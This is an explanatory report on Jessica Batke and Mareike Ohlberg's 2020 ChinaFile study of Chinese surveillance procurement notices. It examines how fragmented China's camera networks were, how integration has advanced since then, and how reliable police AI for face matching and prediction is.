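# Jessica Batke on the gap between China's surveillance ambitions and what its AI can do

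## What did Batke claim, and what can procurement notices show?

Jessica Batke is a China researcher who has written about how the country's government and Communist Party watch citizens and censor the internet. In October 2020, she and Mareike Ohlberg published an analysis of about 76,000 notices in which Chinese officials announced that they wanted to buy surveillance technology or had bought it. National campaigns had pushed local governments to install cameras since the early 2000s. Batke and Ohlberg argued that officials plainly wanted a system that could track anyone anywhere but did not have one, though much outside commentary said the campaigns had already produced it.

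According to ChinaFile, the online magazine that published the analysis, Batke was a research analyst in the US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research from 2009 to 2017, covering Chinese social issues, including developments in Tibet and Xinjiang. Batke then wrote and edited for ChinaFile until 2025, most recently as senior editor for investigations, and now holds fellowships there and at the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank.

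### The claim

In its central passage, ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) criticizes other people's analysis, which "too often mistakes official rhetoric for results". It says China's leaders, however much they might want one, "have not built an all-seeing, all-knowing panopticon". The word comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any moment, and here it means a state that sees everyone all the time. Coordination among the country's millions of cameras was "partial at best", and nobody could be sure how well the equipment worked. But the report states without such doubts that officials wanted to leave no public space where a person might go unwatched.

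The gap Batke describes does not imply that China's surveillance is weak. Near its end, the same report credits the Chinese government with "perhaps the most agile, invasive, and omnipresent surveillance capabilities in the world", and ChinaFile's accompanying summary, *Key Takeaways*, drops the "perhaps". The two claims are compatible because the quotation compares China with other countries, while the gap is measured against an ideal that no country meets.

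The claim is also specific to 2020. Charles Rollet of IPVM, a website that tests video surveillance equipment, told ChinaFile that portraying China as an Orwellian state was inaccurate in 2020 but could become accurate later. The China Project titled its summary of the findings for a general audience *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon*. Later events can therefore make Batke and Ohlberg's account out of date without refuting what they wrote about 2020.

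### How Batke and Ohlberg built the dataset

A procurement notice is a public announcement that a state or Party office wants to buy something or has awarded a contract for it. Chinese law requires agencies to publish these notices (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022, *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State*), and companies need them to bid. ChinaFile used them because reporting on the ground in China had become so difficult, and it did no first-hand reporting there for this work. Reporting there remains difficult. ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) describes data security laws that treat routine information-gathering inside the country as potential espionage. In June 2026, Batke co-organised a workshop in Berlin on how to study China safely, according to ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026).

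Batke and Ohlberg took their procurement notices from one website, the Chinese Government Procurement Network, which they searched using two lists of keywords. The first list concerned the surveillance of public spaces. It included both names of equipment, such as "facial recognition camera", and names of programmes, such as Sharp Eyes, the national campaign begun in 2015 to cover all "key public spaces" with networked video by 2020. The second list covered buyers whose job is to monitor the public: the Public Security Bureaus (the local police authorities), the Party's Politics and Law Commissions, the offices that handle petitions, and the state and Party bodies above them.

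A notice entered the dataset only if it contained a term from the surveillance list and had a term from the buyer list in the field for the purchaser's name. A police order for desks would be left out because it has no surveillance term. A purchase of cameras by an agency whose main work is something else would also be left out, since the agency's name would not match the buyer list.

The search returned 76,375 notices, posted between 29 June 2004 and 19 May 2020. About 7,000 (roughly nine percent) came with supplemental documents, such as contract templates, bidding rules or technical specifications, which sometimes ran to hundreds of pages. Only several hundred notices included a long explanation of why the office wanted the equipment, and the report's three case studies come from these.

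One purchase can generate several notices, such as an announcement, an amendment and an award, and some tenders are never awarded. Batke and Ohlberg therefore made a narrower set of 22,061 notices for contracts labeled as awarded to a company. They used one program to match titles and buyers' names against the official list of Chinese place names, down to the village, and another to extract prices, though the second failed on some notices.

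### How much the authorities bought

By ChinaFile's count, surveillance-related notices increased nearly twentyfold from 2010 to 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment. Batke and Ohlberg found the phrase "human face" in one awarded bid notice from 2009, about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019. Between 2016 and 2020, authorities spent more than 14 billion renminbi (2.1 billion US dollars) through notices that mentioned the Sharp Eyes surveillance programme, a total that excludes all other surveillance programmes.

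The twentyfold increase is in the number of notices, which can rise because offices buy more or because more offices post what they buy. All kinds of notices became scarcer on the website at the end of 2019, probably because of COVID-19, so Batke and Ohlberg did not read the dip in surveillance notices as a fall in surveillance buying. Better posting might likewise account for part of the long rise before the dip, though it would be surprising if it accounted for most of a twentyfold increase. The figure of 998 counties is more reliable because it is a minimum. Counties in the other two thirds may have bought cameras in another year, or bought them without posting a notice.

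### From a wish to an arrest

Several steps separate an official's wish to track people from a police officer acting on an alert, and procurement notices cover only the early ones.

| Step | What procurement notices document |
|---|---|
| An office wants a capability | Well documented where a notice has detailed supplements; otherwise the reader must infer it from the shopping list |
| The office issues a tender | Documented directly |
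| A company wins the contract | Documented where an awarded bid notice exists |
| The company installs the equipment | Not documented, except when a later notice lists what a place already has |
| The system works as specified | Hardly documented; a later notice may complain of shortcomings |
| Police use it against someone | Not documented |

One of ChinaFile's case studies is Xiqiao, a town of roughly 300,000 people in Guangdong province. In July 2019 the town's office for petitions and "stability maintenance" published a plan for 300 cameras compatible with facial recognition, together with poles, lights and rented fibre-optic cable. The reason given in a planning document was a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people". Records of at least six purchases between 2006 and 2019 show that the town aimed to have at least 1,400 cameras. The records don't show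 how many of the cameras work, how often the software picks out the right face, or what officers do when it does.

Batke and Ohlberg concede that what officials propose and even buy is "far from an infallible predictor" of what they install or how well they deploy it, and they call the notices describing the most futuristic software wishlists. The experts they interviewed had the same difficulty. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who had studied the "police clouds" meant to pool citizens' data by province, said the organisation had documented equipment purchases but knew much less about whether anyone had linked the databases.

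Police use is even harder to establish. In February 2020 the authorities caught Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer who had hidden for nearly two months without using a mobile phone but had sometimes gone out for exercise and meals. Facial recognition may or may not have helped the authorities find him. Wang compared finding definitive evidence in such cases to looking for "a needle in the sea".

Sometimes a phone call is enough to show that an agency did not get what it sought in a tender. Qian and colleagues reported that police in the city of Fuzhou wanted a facial recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn, but the front desk manager told Qian's team that the camera there had no facial recognition function and sent no video to the police.

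Procurement notices are less direct evidence of what the government wants than they seem. Bouchard, in *New York Times Reporters Discuss Covering China's Expanding Surveillance State*, quotes the reporter Paul Mozur as saying that such documents let journalists see "exactly what the government wants", in the government's own words. But according to ChinaFile's account of its method, companies act as middlemen in the bidding, post the notices and create the lengthy addenda. Whole passages also recur from place to place. Two counties in Gansu province, for example, used identical language for a system that would give every passer-by a daily risk score. A passage that a contractor has copied is weak evidence of what one county's police had in mind, but better evidence of a national pattern, particularly where the source is central policy. That policy is also on record outside the notices. In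 2015, nine Party and government bodies jointly called for the networking of public video surveillance.

### Which way the errors push

Batke and Ohlberg list the faults of their data and believe that, on balance, their figures are undercounts. They could collect only notices that offices had posted and nobody had yet removed, and some provinces post more diligently than others. Some offices may buy outside the procurement website altogether, and agencies outside the list of buyers may run cameras of their own. A statement such as "at least 998 counties" still holds, because the true number can only be higher. But these gaps make provinces hard to compare, because a province with few notices may buy little or publish little, and the data often do not show which.

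Two faults inflate the numbers. Some purchases generated several notices, so 76,375 is a count of documents, not purchases, although the awarded set removes most of the repetition. Some keywords are also ambiguous. *Ping'an* is part of the name of the Safe Cities programme, but it is also an ordinary word for "peaceful" and appears in many place names. When the authors calculated local budgets, they replaced it with five narrower phrases and accepted only notices with a keyword in the title. These faults could exaggerate the volume of buying, but they have little bearing on whether the purchases produced a working system.

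Deletion could bias the data, because officials are unlikely to delete notices at random. Only 176 of the 76,375 notices, about 0.2 percent, came from Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state was then building its most intrusive surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Batke and Ohlberg think officials there probably removed notices after journalists wrote about them, or never posted them. If officials elsewhere also hid their most sensitive purchases, the surviving notices make the surveillance system look less intrusive and patchier than it really was. That error would favour Batke and Ohlberg's conclusion, which makes it the most serious weakness in the data.

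Later work has not solved this problem. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, used procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) gives the number from Xinjiang as 112,077, dated from September 2020 to April 2025. That figure counts all the records C4ADS searched, before any filter for surveillance, so it should not be compared directly with the 176. According to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), C4ADS flagged a record only if it contained at least two of 165 surveillance terms, and 368 Xinjiang contracts met that test. Public Security Bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of them.

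The closest match for ChinaFile's 176 is therefore between 55 and 368, and the comparison is rough because the filters differ and the periods do not overlap. Xinjiang may have published few notices, or done most of its buying before 2020. C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on government websites. Researchers of the Chinese military face the same limit. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 public award notices for AI-related goods and services and judged that these almost certainly understate what the armed forces buy.

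Any archive of tenders will also make a system look unfinished, because offices advertise for things they lack. Batke and Ohlberg take officials' attempts to buy integration software as a sign that surveillance in China was still an "unfinished patchwork". That inference is sound for the day of the tender, but the notices do not cover installation or performance, so they cannot show whether the purchase closed the gap. Specifications, on the other hand, may make the equipment look better than it is. Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told ChinaFile that companies vying for these contracts probably overstate what their products can do.

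Most of these problems do little to weaken the finding about intent, since missing notices would only add to the evidence for it. The main risk is that the few hundred offices that explained themselves at length were keener on surveillance than the rest. ChinaFile places one of them, Xiqiao, on the leading edge of surveillance practice. The finding that no all-seeing system existed is weaker because it has to rely on evidence from outside the purchase records, such as the central government's own complaints about poor networking and the judgement of specialists.

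Other newsrooms have since worked from the same archive. The New York Times based its 2022 investigation into the reach of Chinese data collection on more than 100,000 bidding documents gathered by ChinaFile, in research that ChinaFile says built on Batke and Ohlberg's article. ChinaFile also gave the Associated Press more than 4,000 procurement bids for its 2025 investigation of American suppliers (Kang, 2025, *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police*). Because the evidence overlaps, where these investigations agree with Batke and Ohlberg about what the police sought to buy, they provide weaker confirmation than independent evidence would.

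The AP also had classified blueprints, interviews with more than 100 people, and more than 20,000 leaked emails from a surveillance company whose software police used in Xinjiang. With sources like these, reporters can show what happens to the people being watched. The Associated Press (2025) describes a farming family in Jiangsu province, the Yangs, who want to petition Beijing over the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and the authorities receive their train and hotel bookings. They have tried to go to Beijing some 20 times in recent years, and masked men have seized them, often before they could set out.

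## How fragmented and uneven was the system?

To stop the Yangs on their way to Beijing, the authorities have to combine footage from outside a house with train and hotel bookings. Batke and Ohlberg say links between such data were patchy in 2020 largely because thousands of offices had bought their equipment separately, in response to one national campaign after another.

### Four campaigns and 8,500 buyers

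Batke and Ohlberg trace four surveillance campaigns in ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, a companion to the main report. Safe Cities began the nationwide push for video surveillance in 2003. Skynet grew out of it in 2005 and promised round-the-clock coverage of major districts, with 20 million cameras in 16 provinces and cities. Smart Cities followed in 2012 and used internet-connected devices for traffic management as well as policing. The Ministry of Public Security oversaw these three campaigns, which focused on urban areas. Sharp Eyes, launched by a wider group of state and Party bodies in 2015, extended coverage to the countryside and aimed to connect rural systems with urban ones.

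The campaigns reached different places at different times, and each left behind equipment that needed maintenance. Police in Beihai, a city in Guangxi, still pay for two of them separately. Beihai's Public Security Bureau has a Skynet service contract for at least 3,560 rented camera services and 15 back-end systems. Its *Beihai Safe City Phase Three* maintenance project for 2026–2028 covers other equipment, including systems for schools, residential areas and traffic lights.

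ChinaFile counted more than 8,500 state and Party agencies, from towns up to national bodies, as buyers in roughly 22,000 awarded bid notices. On average, each agency awarded fewer than three contracts over 16 years. Public Security Bureaus accounted for about 65 percent of the notices, offices with "people's government" in their names for 16 percent, and urban management bureaus, which run an unarmed force that keeps order on the streets, for 6 percent.

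About a tenth of the notices came from Party bodies, mostly the Politics and Law Commissions that supervise the police. Their systems fed into the wider local network but stayed under the Party's direct control. A single town could therefore have police cameras, Party cameras and street-management cameras, each with its own contractor.

### Who paid

Beijing set the targets, but local governments had to find most of the money. In ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, Batke and Ohlberg cite 3.1 billion renminbi in central funding for Sharp Eyes from its launch to the end of 2017. Some cities received direct subsidies, including Xiamen, which got 23 million renminbi for its video-sharing platforms. Other local governments improvised. Shawan, a county in Xinjiang, listed a budget of zero for a project estimated to cost 105.1 million renminbi, because a public-private partnership would pay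 for it. Its planners also proposed using the camera poles for street lights, to save money, and for advertising screens.

Surveillance spending varied greatly between places and from year to year. In some years, a locality's surveillance purchases equalled half its total public security expenses. Local motives differed too. Raoyang county in Hebei spent more than 191 million renminbi over several years, apparently to break up a gang that was stealing oil and gas.

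Batke and Ohlberg looked more closely at seven localities, choosing ones where their program had extracted most of the prices. Zhoukou, a city of 11 million people in Henan, spent 270 million renminbi on surveillance in 2018. That was nearly as much as its education budget and 2.5 times its environmental protection budget. Fengtai, a Beijing district of 2 million, spent 127 million that year, while its Education Commission spent nearly 6 billion. ChinaFile suggests several possible explanations for Fengtai's lower figure, including that the district already had most of its equipment or that officials in the capital were more careful about what they published.

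The contrast between Fengtai, a Beijing district, and Zhoukou is less stark than it looks. Fengtai spent about 64 renminbi per resident on surveillance, and Zhoukou about 25. According to the figures, Fengtai spent about 3,000 renminbi per resident on education and Zhoukou only about 25. That gap is hard to believe, and Zhoukou's education figure probably covers one city-level office and leaves out most of its schools. The comparison does show that a poor place could strain its budget and still buy less surveillance than a rich place bought easily.

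### Three places compared

The plans in ChinaFile's main report differ as much as the budgets.

| | Xiqiao, Guangdong | Chongxin, Gansu | Shawan, Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the plan | 2019 | 2019 | 2017 |
| Earlier cameras | More than 1,100 | Not given | 484 |
| Cameras sought | 300 | Nearly 400 | 4,791 |
| Of these, listed for facial recognition | 300 | 5 | 70 |
| Sites for facial recognition | Shops, restaurants, bus stations, kindergartens and others | Bus station (3), temple (2) | Mosques (50) and other crowded places |

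Xiqiao's purchases would give it roughly five cameras per thousand residents. Shawan had about two per thousand in 2017 and wanted more than twenty. Yet only 1.5 percent of the cameras in Shawan's plan were for facial recognition, about the same share as in Chongxin. These cameras cost more than ordinary ones, so local governments tended to put them where they expected the most useful images or the most trouble. Facial recognition is not limited to these cameras, because the software can work with any camera whose pictures are sharp enough.

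Local planners also had different ways of deciding where cameras should go. Xiqiao's planners listed daily needs, such as food, clothing, health care and entertainment, and then ranked sites by how easily a camera could get a clear view of each face. Security checkpoints where people queue were ideal, and pavements were difficult. Shawan's planners wanted to control every road into the county to form a closed "circle", with camera checkpoints along the highways every 3 kilometres in the main urban areas and every 15 kilometres in the countryside. Officials in Fujian, Jiangxi and Jiangsu divided up their territory in similar ways.

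### How different was Xinjiang?

Batke and Ohlberg concluded that Xinjiang differed from the rest of China mainly in whom the authorities watched. Officials there targeted all members of certain ethnic and religious groups, while those elsewhere concentrated on key persons, possible criminals and outsiders. In Shawan, for example, planners assigned 50 of their 70 facial recognition cameras to mosques, even though nearly two thirds of residents are Han, China's majority group, and only 5 percent are Uyghur.

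Authorities in other provinces were also ordering most of the technology. Authorities in Shawan, Guangdong, Gansu, Fujian and Beijing all wanted "WiFi sniffers", which pick up identifying data from passing phones. Those in Shawan, Shandong and Heilongjiang wanted platforms to send video from hotels, shops and schools to the police. Several buyers in Guangxi and Beijing even asked for cameras that could tell whether a person was Uyghur.

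Darren Byler, an anthropologist then at the University of Colorado, told ChinaFile that no region outside Xinjiang had checkpoints and "convenience police stations" (small neighbourhood outposts) to the same extent, although Tibet had the outposts too. Checkpoints also make the technology more powerful, because people present an identity number and are photographed at the same moment, whereas software must identify the faces that street cameras capture. Shawan's authorities hoped to use such checkpoint records to train a tracking system. Two regions with the same cameras could therefore have very different abilities to follow people.

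The evidence for the comparison is limited. ChinaFile found few notices from Xinjiang, and the county it examined in detail is in the region's north and has a Han majority, while the share of Uyghurs and other minorities is much higher in the south. The notices are good evidence that other provinces wanted Xinjiang's tools, but weaker evidence that Xinjiang had no others.

### What happens at a county line

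Integration means linking cameras and databases so that different offices can use the same information. It is horizontal when it connects departments or neighbouring regions, and vertical when it connects a county to its city, province and ministry. Beijing's 2019 plan for a city-wide Sharp Eyes platform was largely horizontal. The platform would collect footage from about 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments, with room for a million, and keep it for at least 30 days. Police in Gansu wanted vertical integration, so that provincial, city and county officers could all see the same information.

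Without these links, police can lose track of people who cross from one jurisdiction into another. Suppose police in one county have listed a petitioner as a key person. When a camera at the bus station captures her face, software matches it to the list and alerts an officer. She then takes a bus to the next county, where the police bought their system from another company and load their own lists into it. Unless somebody has sent them her photograph, their system won't identify her. ChinaFile wrote that even the most sophisticated systems "may go blind" at this point.

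A stranger may still attract attention. Dozens of procurement notices specified cameras that could detect a car entering the area for the first time, and some specified software that raised people's risk scores for a first visit. The second county might therefore notice the petitioner without knowing who she was. Her train ticket or hotel registration could also reveal her presence without any camera.

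In the 2015 policy behind Sharp Eyes, China's leaders listed inadequate planning and "unstandardized networking and sharing" among the faults that had "severely restricted" the system's development. The 2020 deadline for Sharp Eyes followed an earlier one. China Trade News (2012) reported that the Ministry of Public Security had told police forces to achieve nationwide video sharing by 2015.

### Was there more order than the patchwork suggests?

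Samantha Hoffman, then a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned ChinaFile against treating the system as "all chaos". She saw "a lot of standardization", both in government and in industry alliances, and argued that a project built up over decades can be effective long before it is complete. She thought China scholars often overestimated the difficulty of technical problems that companies were already solving.

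The history of the technical standard supports Hoffman. The national standard GB/T 28181, which took effect in June 2012, specified how networked cameras and platforms should exchange video and control signals. Tian Guang, an executive at a surveillance company, told China Trade News that the first round of Safe Cities projects had followed no standard. By 2020, procurement notices from around the country cited common protocols. Thousands of separate buyers can end up with compatible equipment if they all use the same specification.

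Compatible equipment still has to be connected, however, and this work was incomplete even in Shanghai, one of China's richest cities. In July 2026, 14 years after GB/T 28181 came into force, the police of the city's Changning district (2026) published a tender to upgrade a video system that already followed the standard. They said the system connected only cameras the police had built. It could not take in those of shops, housing compounds and other outside owners, and it shared too little with the rest of the district government.

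The same tender also fits Hoffman's account of slow accumulation. The existing system can manage a million video sources and send out 3,000 streams at once, and the upgrade should take six months. Hoffman was right that the foundations were more orderly than the number of buyers suggests. But links between offices were missing, as Batke and Ohlberg said, and some in Changning still were in 2026. The two sides disagree about how much a missing link matters, which depends on whether the police need the cameras it would connect them to.

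### Integration since 2020

In January 2025 China's premier signed the first national regulation on public video systems, which took effect on 1 April 2025. The government had been working on it for years. The first draft came out the year after the Sharp Eyes policy, according to Sixth Tone's *China Unveils First Draft Law on Public Video Surveillance*. The State Council, China's cabinet, presented the regulation as a way to protect privacy as well as public security. It bans cameras in places such as hotel rooms and toilets, and requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days.

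*China; Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) contains the full text of the regulations and a summary by Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress. The regulations largely confirm the division of labour that fragmented the system. Local governments plan and pay for cameras in streets and squares, while the operators of shopping centres, schools and stations install their own. Local governments must avoid duplicate construction, but no article requires anyone to connect a camera to a wider network.

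Operators of the main kinds of public camera system must now register them with the county police, giving each system's location and the number and type of its cameras. Both Beijing's Public Security Bureau and the police of Nan'an district in Chongqing directed operators to the same online platform, run by the Ministry of Public Security. If operators comply, the ministry will have something close to a national inventory of public cameras. The inventory would not include video, but the police could use it to find out whom to ask for footage and which systems they have yet to connect. Under a separate regulation, in force since August 2025, government departments must use shared data where it exists instead of collecting it again, according to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025).

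A more direct answer to the county-line problem appears in a technical specification that Shanghai's Public Security Bureau issued in 2022 or later. It describes an order of 2020 in which the Ministry of Public Security told every region to join a national system for finding people it calls "ZDRY", apparently the initials of the Chinese for key persons. The system works in four steps:

1. The ministry converts photographs of listed people into numerical templates and sends these to the provinces in encrypted form.
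2. Each province compares the templates with the faces its own cameras capture.
3. When it finds a match, it reports the time and place to the ministry, within two hours for a live sighting.
4. The ministry looks up the person's identity and sends it back.

Under this design, the system would still be able to spot the petitioner on the bus. The second county would not need her photograph or a link to the first county, because the province would check its cameras against the national list. The ministry would not need to store all of the country's video in one place either. Batke and Ohlberg's observation that no single database held all of China's surveillance data may well still be true, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2020.

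It is unclear how much of the design is in operation. The Shanghai police wrote that they urgently needed the equipment for it on the internal police network and had not yet built it. But the ministry grades the provinces on their performance and automatically samples their face-capture cameras every month, which suggests that a good number of them were already sending data.

Shanghai's own data was fragmented too, because its 16 districts had used software from different companies to sort captured faces into anonymous files. The city wanted machines that could merge these into one file per person, with a single record of that person's movements. The police also had to redevelop some video services because Shanghai had shut down its "police cloud", the kind of pooled database that Human Rights Watch had investigated earlier.

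Tenders from 2026 show efforts to connect systems, but agencies still buy separately. Shanghai's part of a national police big-data programme (2026) includes a new channel to carry video from the police camera network into the police data zone. In March, Minhang district's data bureau (2026), the police and the city operations centre jointly issued common rules on building and sharing video resources. But Shanghai's transport commission (2026) runs its own platform with more than 50,000 feeds and considers it outdated. The city's metro and bus police are buying their own network for about 4.3 million renminbi, and Hongkou (2026) and Huangpu (2026) districts pay for camera maintenance under separate contracts.

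The 2020 finding about scattered buyers has therefore held up well, at least in Shanghai. So has the finding that integration lagged official targets. In November 2024, the government of Putuo (2024), another Shanghai district, still listed full coverage and full sharing as goals. The remark about the county line is now the most outdated. It remains plausible for an ordinary person who is not on a list, or for cameras outside the police network. For someone on the national list, crossing into another county no longer reliably prevents detection, though the risk probably still varies by province, given Shanghai's delay in joining the system.

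## How well does the AI do what buyers and vendors say?

Under the ministry's design, police in the next county can find the listed petitioner only if their software matches her face correctly. Face matching was one of the simpler things officials wanted from AI by 2020. They also hoped to buy software that could recognize people in disguise, learn people's habits and identify future terrorists. Later reporting suggests that police can match faces and search footage, but it contains very little evidence that they can predict who will cause trouble.

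### What officials wanted by 2020

Facial recognition became a routine purchase within a decade. The number of awarded bid notices mentioning a "human face" rose from one in 2009 to 470 in 2019. Each notice counts once, whether it covers five cameras or 300, so the figures are a better guide to how widely the technology spread than to how much of it there was.

Some buyers wanted more than a simple match. According to ChinaFile, police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, sought an algorithm that could spot people wearing masks, wigs or fake moustaches. They also wanted to load up to five blacklists, with a different alarm for each. A Party commission in the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou bought a system with room for 999 lists, each with its own alarm threshold.

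Facial recognition software calculates how similar two faces are, so police must set a threshold for how high the score has to be to sound an alarm. If they lower the threshold, they catch more people on the list but also stop more strangers who resemble them. A buyer therefore needs to know both the share of listed people the system misses and the share of strangers it flags, neither of which can be learned from a single claim of accuracy.

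### The Harbin tender

In 2017, the Public Security Bureau of Xiangfang, a district of the north-eastern city of Harbin, published a tender for software that included a key person control module, which would combine someone's phone data, rail tickets and hotel stays. Combining these records takes little AI, but phone companies, the railway and hotels must all keep them up to date and supply them, and the records need a common identifier, such as the national identity number, to link them.

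The fund analysis module would use bank card and transaction records to reconstruct a person's international financial relationships. Chinese banks can supply records of their side of each transfer, but foreign banks hold the records of the other side, and cash payments may leave no record.

The orbit analysis module would map a person's daily travels so that police could "spot any abnormalities and intervene in advance". To do this, the software needs frequent sightings and a record of that person's normal movements. Even then, a new job or a sick parent can change someone's movements as much as a plot would.

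Police could use the multivariate analysis module to link people through the hotels, internet cafes and flights they had in common, but many of these links would be coincidences. A flight with 150 passengers creates 11,175 pairs of people, nearly all of no interest to the police, so they need a way to pick out the links that matter.

Xiangfang's police also wanted to train computers on old cases of "terrorism and violence" and then have them "classify and make predictions about all people". Unlike the other modules, which mostly organise records of past behaviour, this one has to estimate what people will do. It needs many past cases, comparable data on people who never became violent, and police who can tolerate its false alarms.

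Past cases can also be misleading training data. ChinaFile cites a 2016 warning from the American Civil Liberties Union that police statistics mainly record what officers respond to, not all the crime that occurs. Officials in Xinjiang apply the word "terrorism" to a wide range of behaviour. Software trained on such files may learn whom the police tend to accuse rather than who is dangerous.

The tender is good evidence that the police wanted a prediction module, but not that a company could supply one, that the databases were linked, or that anyone ever compared the predictions with what happened. Software could also "make predictions about all people" without being accurate, for example by giving every resident of Harbin a random score.

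### Why rare events are hard to predict

In an example with invented numbers, a district has one million adults, of whom 100 will commit a violent attack in the coming year. Software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

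Only 90 of the 10,089 people flagged, or 0.9 percent, will attack anyone. There are so many innocent people that 1 percent of them far outnumber 90 percent of the attackers. For even half the alerts to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 innocent people.

The vendor could still truthfully advertise this product as 99 percent accurate, because it classifies 989,991 of the million people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be even more accurate, at 99.99 percent.

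Whether police can tolerate 10,000 false alarms a year depends on what they do about each one. They could hardly put 10,000 people under constant watch, but they could telephone or visit 28 a day. A much smaller share of alarms is also false when the event being predicted is common. Some petitioners try to reach Beijing again and again, so software that picks likely travellers from a list of known petitioners has a far easier task than Xiangfang's terrorism module.

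### Who has a reason to exaggerate?

Albert Fox Cahn warned ChinaFile that companies competing for contracts probably overstate what their products can do. This was his expert judgement, and neither Batke nor Ohlberg had tested any of the products. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) note in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that state bodies that adopt AI, like the vendors, benefit from looking advanced and in step with national policy. They did not examine in detail the claims they collected, and accept that some may be marketing or propaganda.

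Tiandy said that its camera, on show at a Beijing police fair in June 2026, could measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of six people at once, in about ten seconds, with more than 90 percent accuracy (Albee Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Police can't judge that figure without knowing how far a reading can differ from a doctor's and still count as accurate.

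*AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main reason China is becoming safer and cites a 12.8 percent fall in criminal cases in 2025. But that is a national figure, and it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI rather than to other changes that year.

Some buyers specified how accurate the software or services had to be. ChinaFile's *Message Control* examines some 3,100 notices, dated from 2007 to August 2020, for software and services to monitor online opinion. The Propaganda Department of Beijing's Shijingshan district demanded early warnings that were at least 80 percent accurate. Tibet's High People's Court wanted web pages analysed with more than 95 percent accuracy, and six months later a Beijing urban management office asked for identical specifications. The match suggests copying more than it suggests that either office tested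 what it needed.

These buyers expected the software to need human help. Beijing's traffic police wanted at least three analysts on duty around the clock to screen the software's findings and check them by hand. The national tax administration asked for a team of ten working in three shifts.

Mistakes may also be hard to see. Traffic police in Lanzhou planned to use a program called Eagle to bury negative posts by promoting other content. Jeffrey Knockel of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told ChinaFile that such systems always produce false positives and false negatives. Because Eagle deletes nothing, people would struggle to tell whether it had censored them.

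### Alerts that police acted on

In *'An Invisible Cage'*, a New York Times investigation, Mozur, Xiao and Liu (2022) call the new policing technology "largely unproven", but report two cases from 2020 in which police acted on its alerts. In southern China, software flagged a woman's marriage as suspicious, and the authorities refused to let her join her husband in Hong Kong. Police had found that the couple were seldom in the same place and had not spent the Spring Festival together. In northern China, an alert about a man who kept entering a residential compound with different companions led police to a pyramid scheme.

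Ryan and colleagues describe a third case, from Hangzhou, where a police system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This shows that the software was running and that somebody responded to it, which procurement notices cannot show. But all three stories come from the police or state media, which had good reason to publicise successes and did not say how many alerts produced no result.

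The fugitive's case is the most convincing, because police can confirm a man's identity once they catch him. In the marriage case, the only sign that the alert was right is that the police agreed with it. Predictions of protest are even harder to check, because if officers stop a petitioner at her door, nobody finds out whether she would have gone to Beijing.

Much of what companies sell as prediction is simpler. In 2017 the founder of the AI company Megvii promised a system that could predict crimes, and a later company presentation offered to "dig out ordinary people who seem innocent". Mozur and colleagues found that software based on police's existing beliefs was more common. A product from Megvii's rival Yitu had a fill-in-the-blank menu that let police request a warning whenever, say, four people with a history of protest entered the same park. Police in Nanning bought software in 2020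 to look for more than three key persons checking into the same or nearby hotels.

Such a rule needs no machine learning and no past cases. If the hotel data arrives, the alert will be correct only in the sense that the people did check in. The police still have to work out whether they were planning anything.

Tianjin's police came closer to buying real prediction in 2022, with Hikvision software that scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. Its inputs include past trips and family relationships, and officers can describe a person's temperament as "paranoid" or "meticulous". The procurement document calls for raising the risk level of people who have low social status or have suffered a major tragedy. It leaves training machine-learning models on the data for later. So the software was probably at first a scorecard that turned officials' assumptions into numbers. Mozur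 and colleagues report no test of its scores.

Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner from Shandong, gives one of the few accounts from someone under surveillance. In January 2022 he travelled to Beijing by switching off his phone, paying cash, buying train tickets to false destinations and hiring private drivers to avoid checkpoints. Zhang says officers now come to his house whenever his phone is off. If switching off the phone prompts these visits, the police are relying on a very crude signal.

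### New AI on old cameras

Since 2022, the products on offer have become more ambitious. Vivian Wang described a police technology conference in Beijing in *China's security state sells an AI dream* (New York Times, November 2025). A government researcher there said patrol robots could learn to look out for protest banners. A chief executive suggested that software could help police understand people's state of mind from their medical history, online shopping and smart home appliances. Wang found it hard to tell which products worked.

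Local governments had made a few actual purchases. One exhibitor, SDIC Intelligence, had won a $2 million contract to help the city of Dongguan profile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact books. It had also sold a county in the south-west a $200,000 platform for analysing where people often go. Wang thought some of the technology was probably already in use, but the contracts alone don't establish that or show how good the profiles are.

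Other ideas have not reached the market. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that would flag incidents as they begin and review footage of any it missed. Many Chinese institutions proposed similar systems over the previous year. An inventor can patent such a design without showing that it detects incidents.

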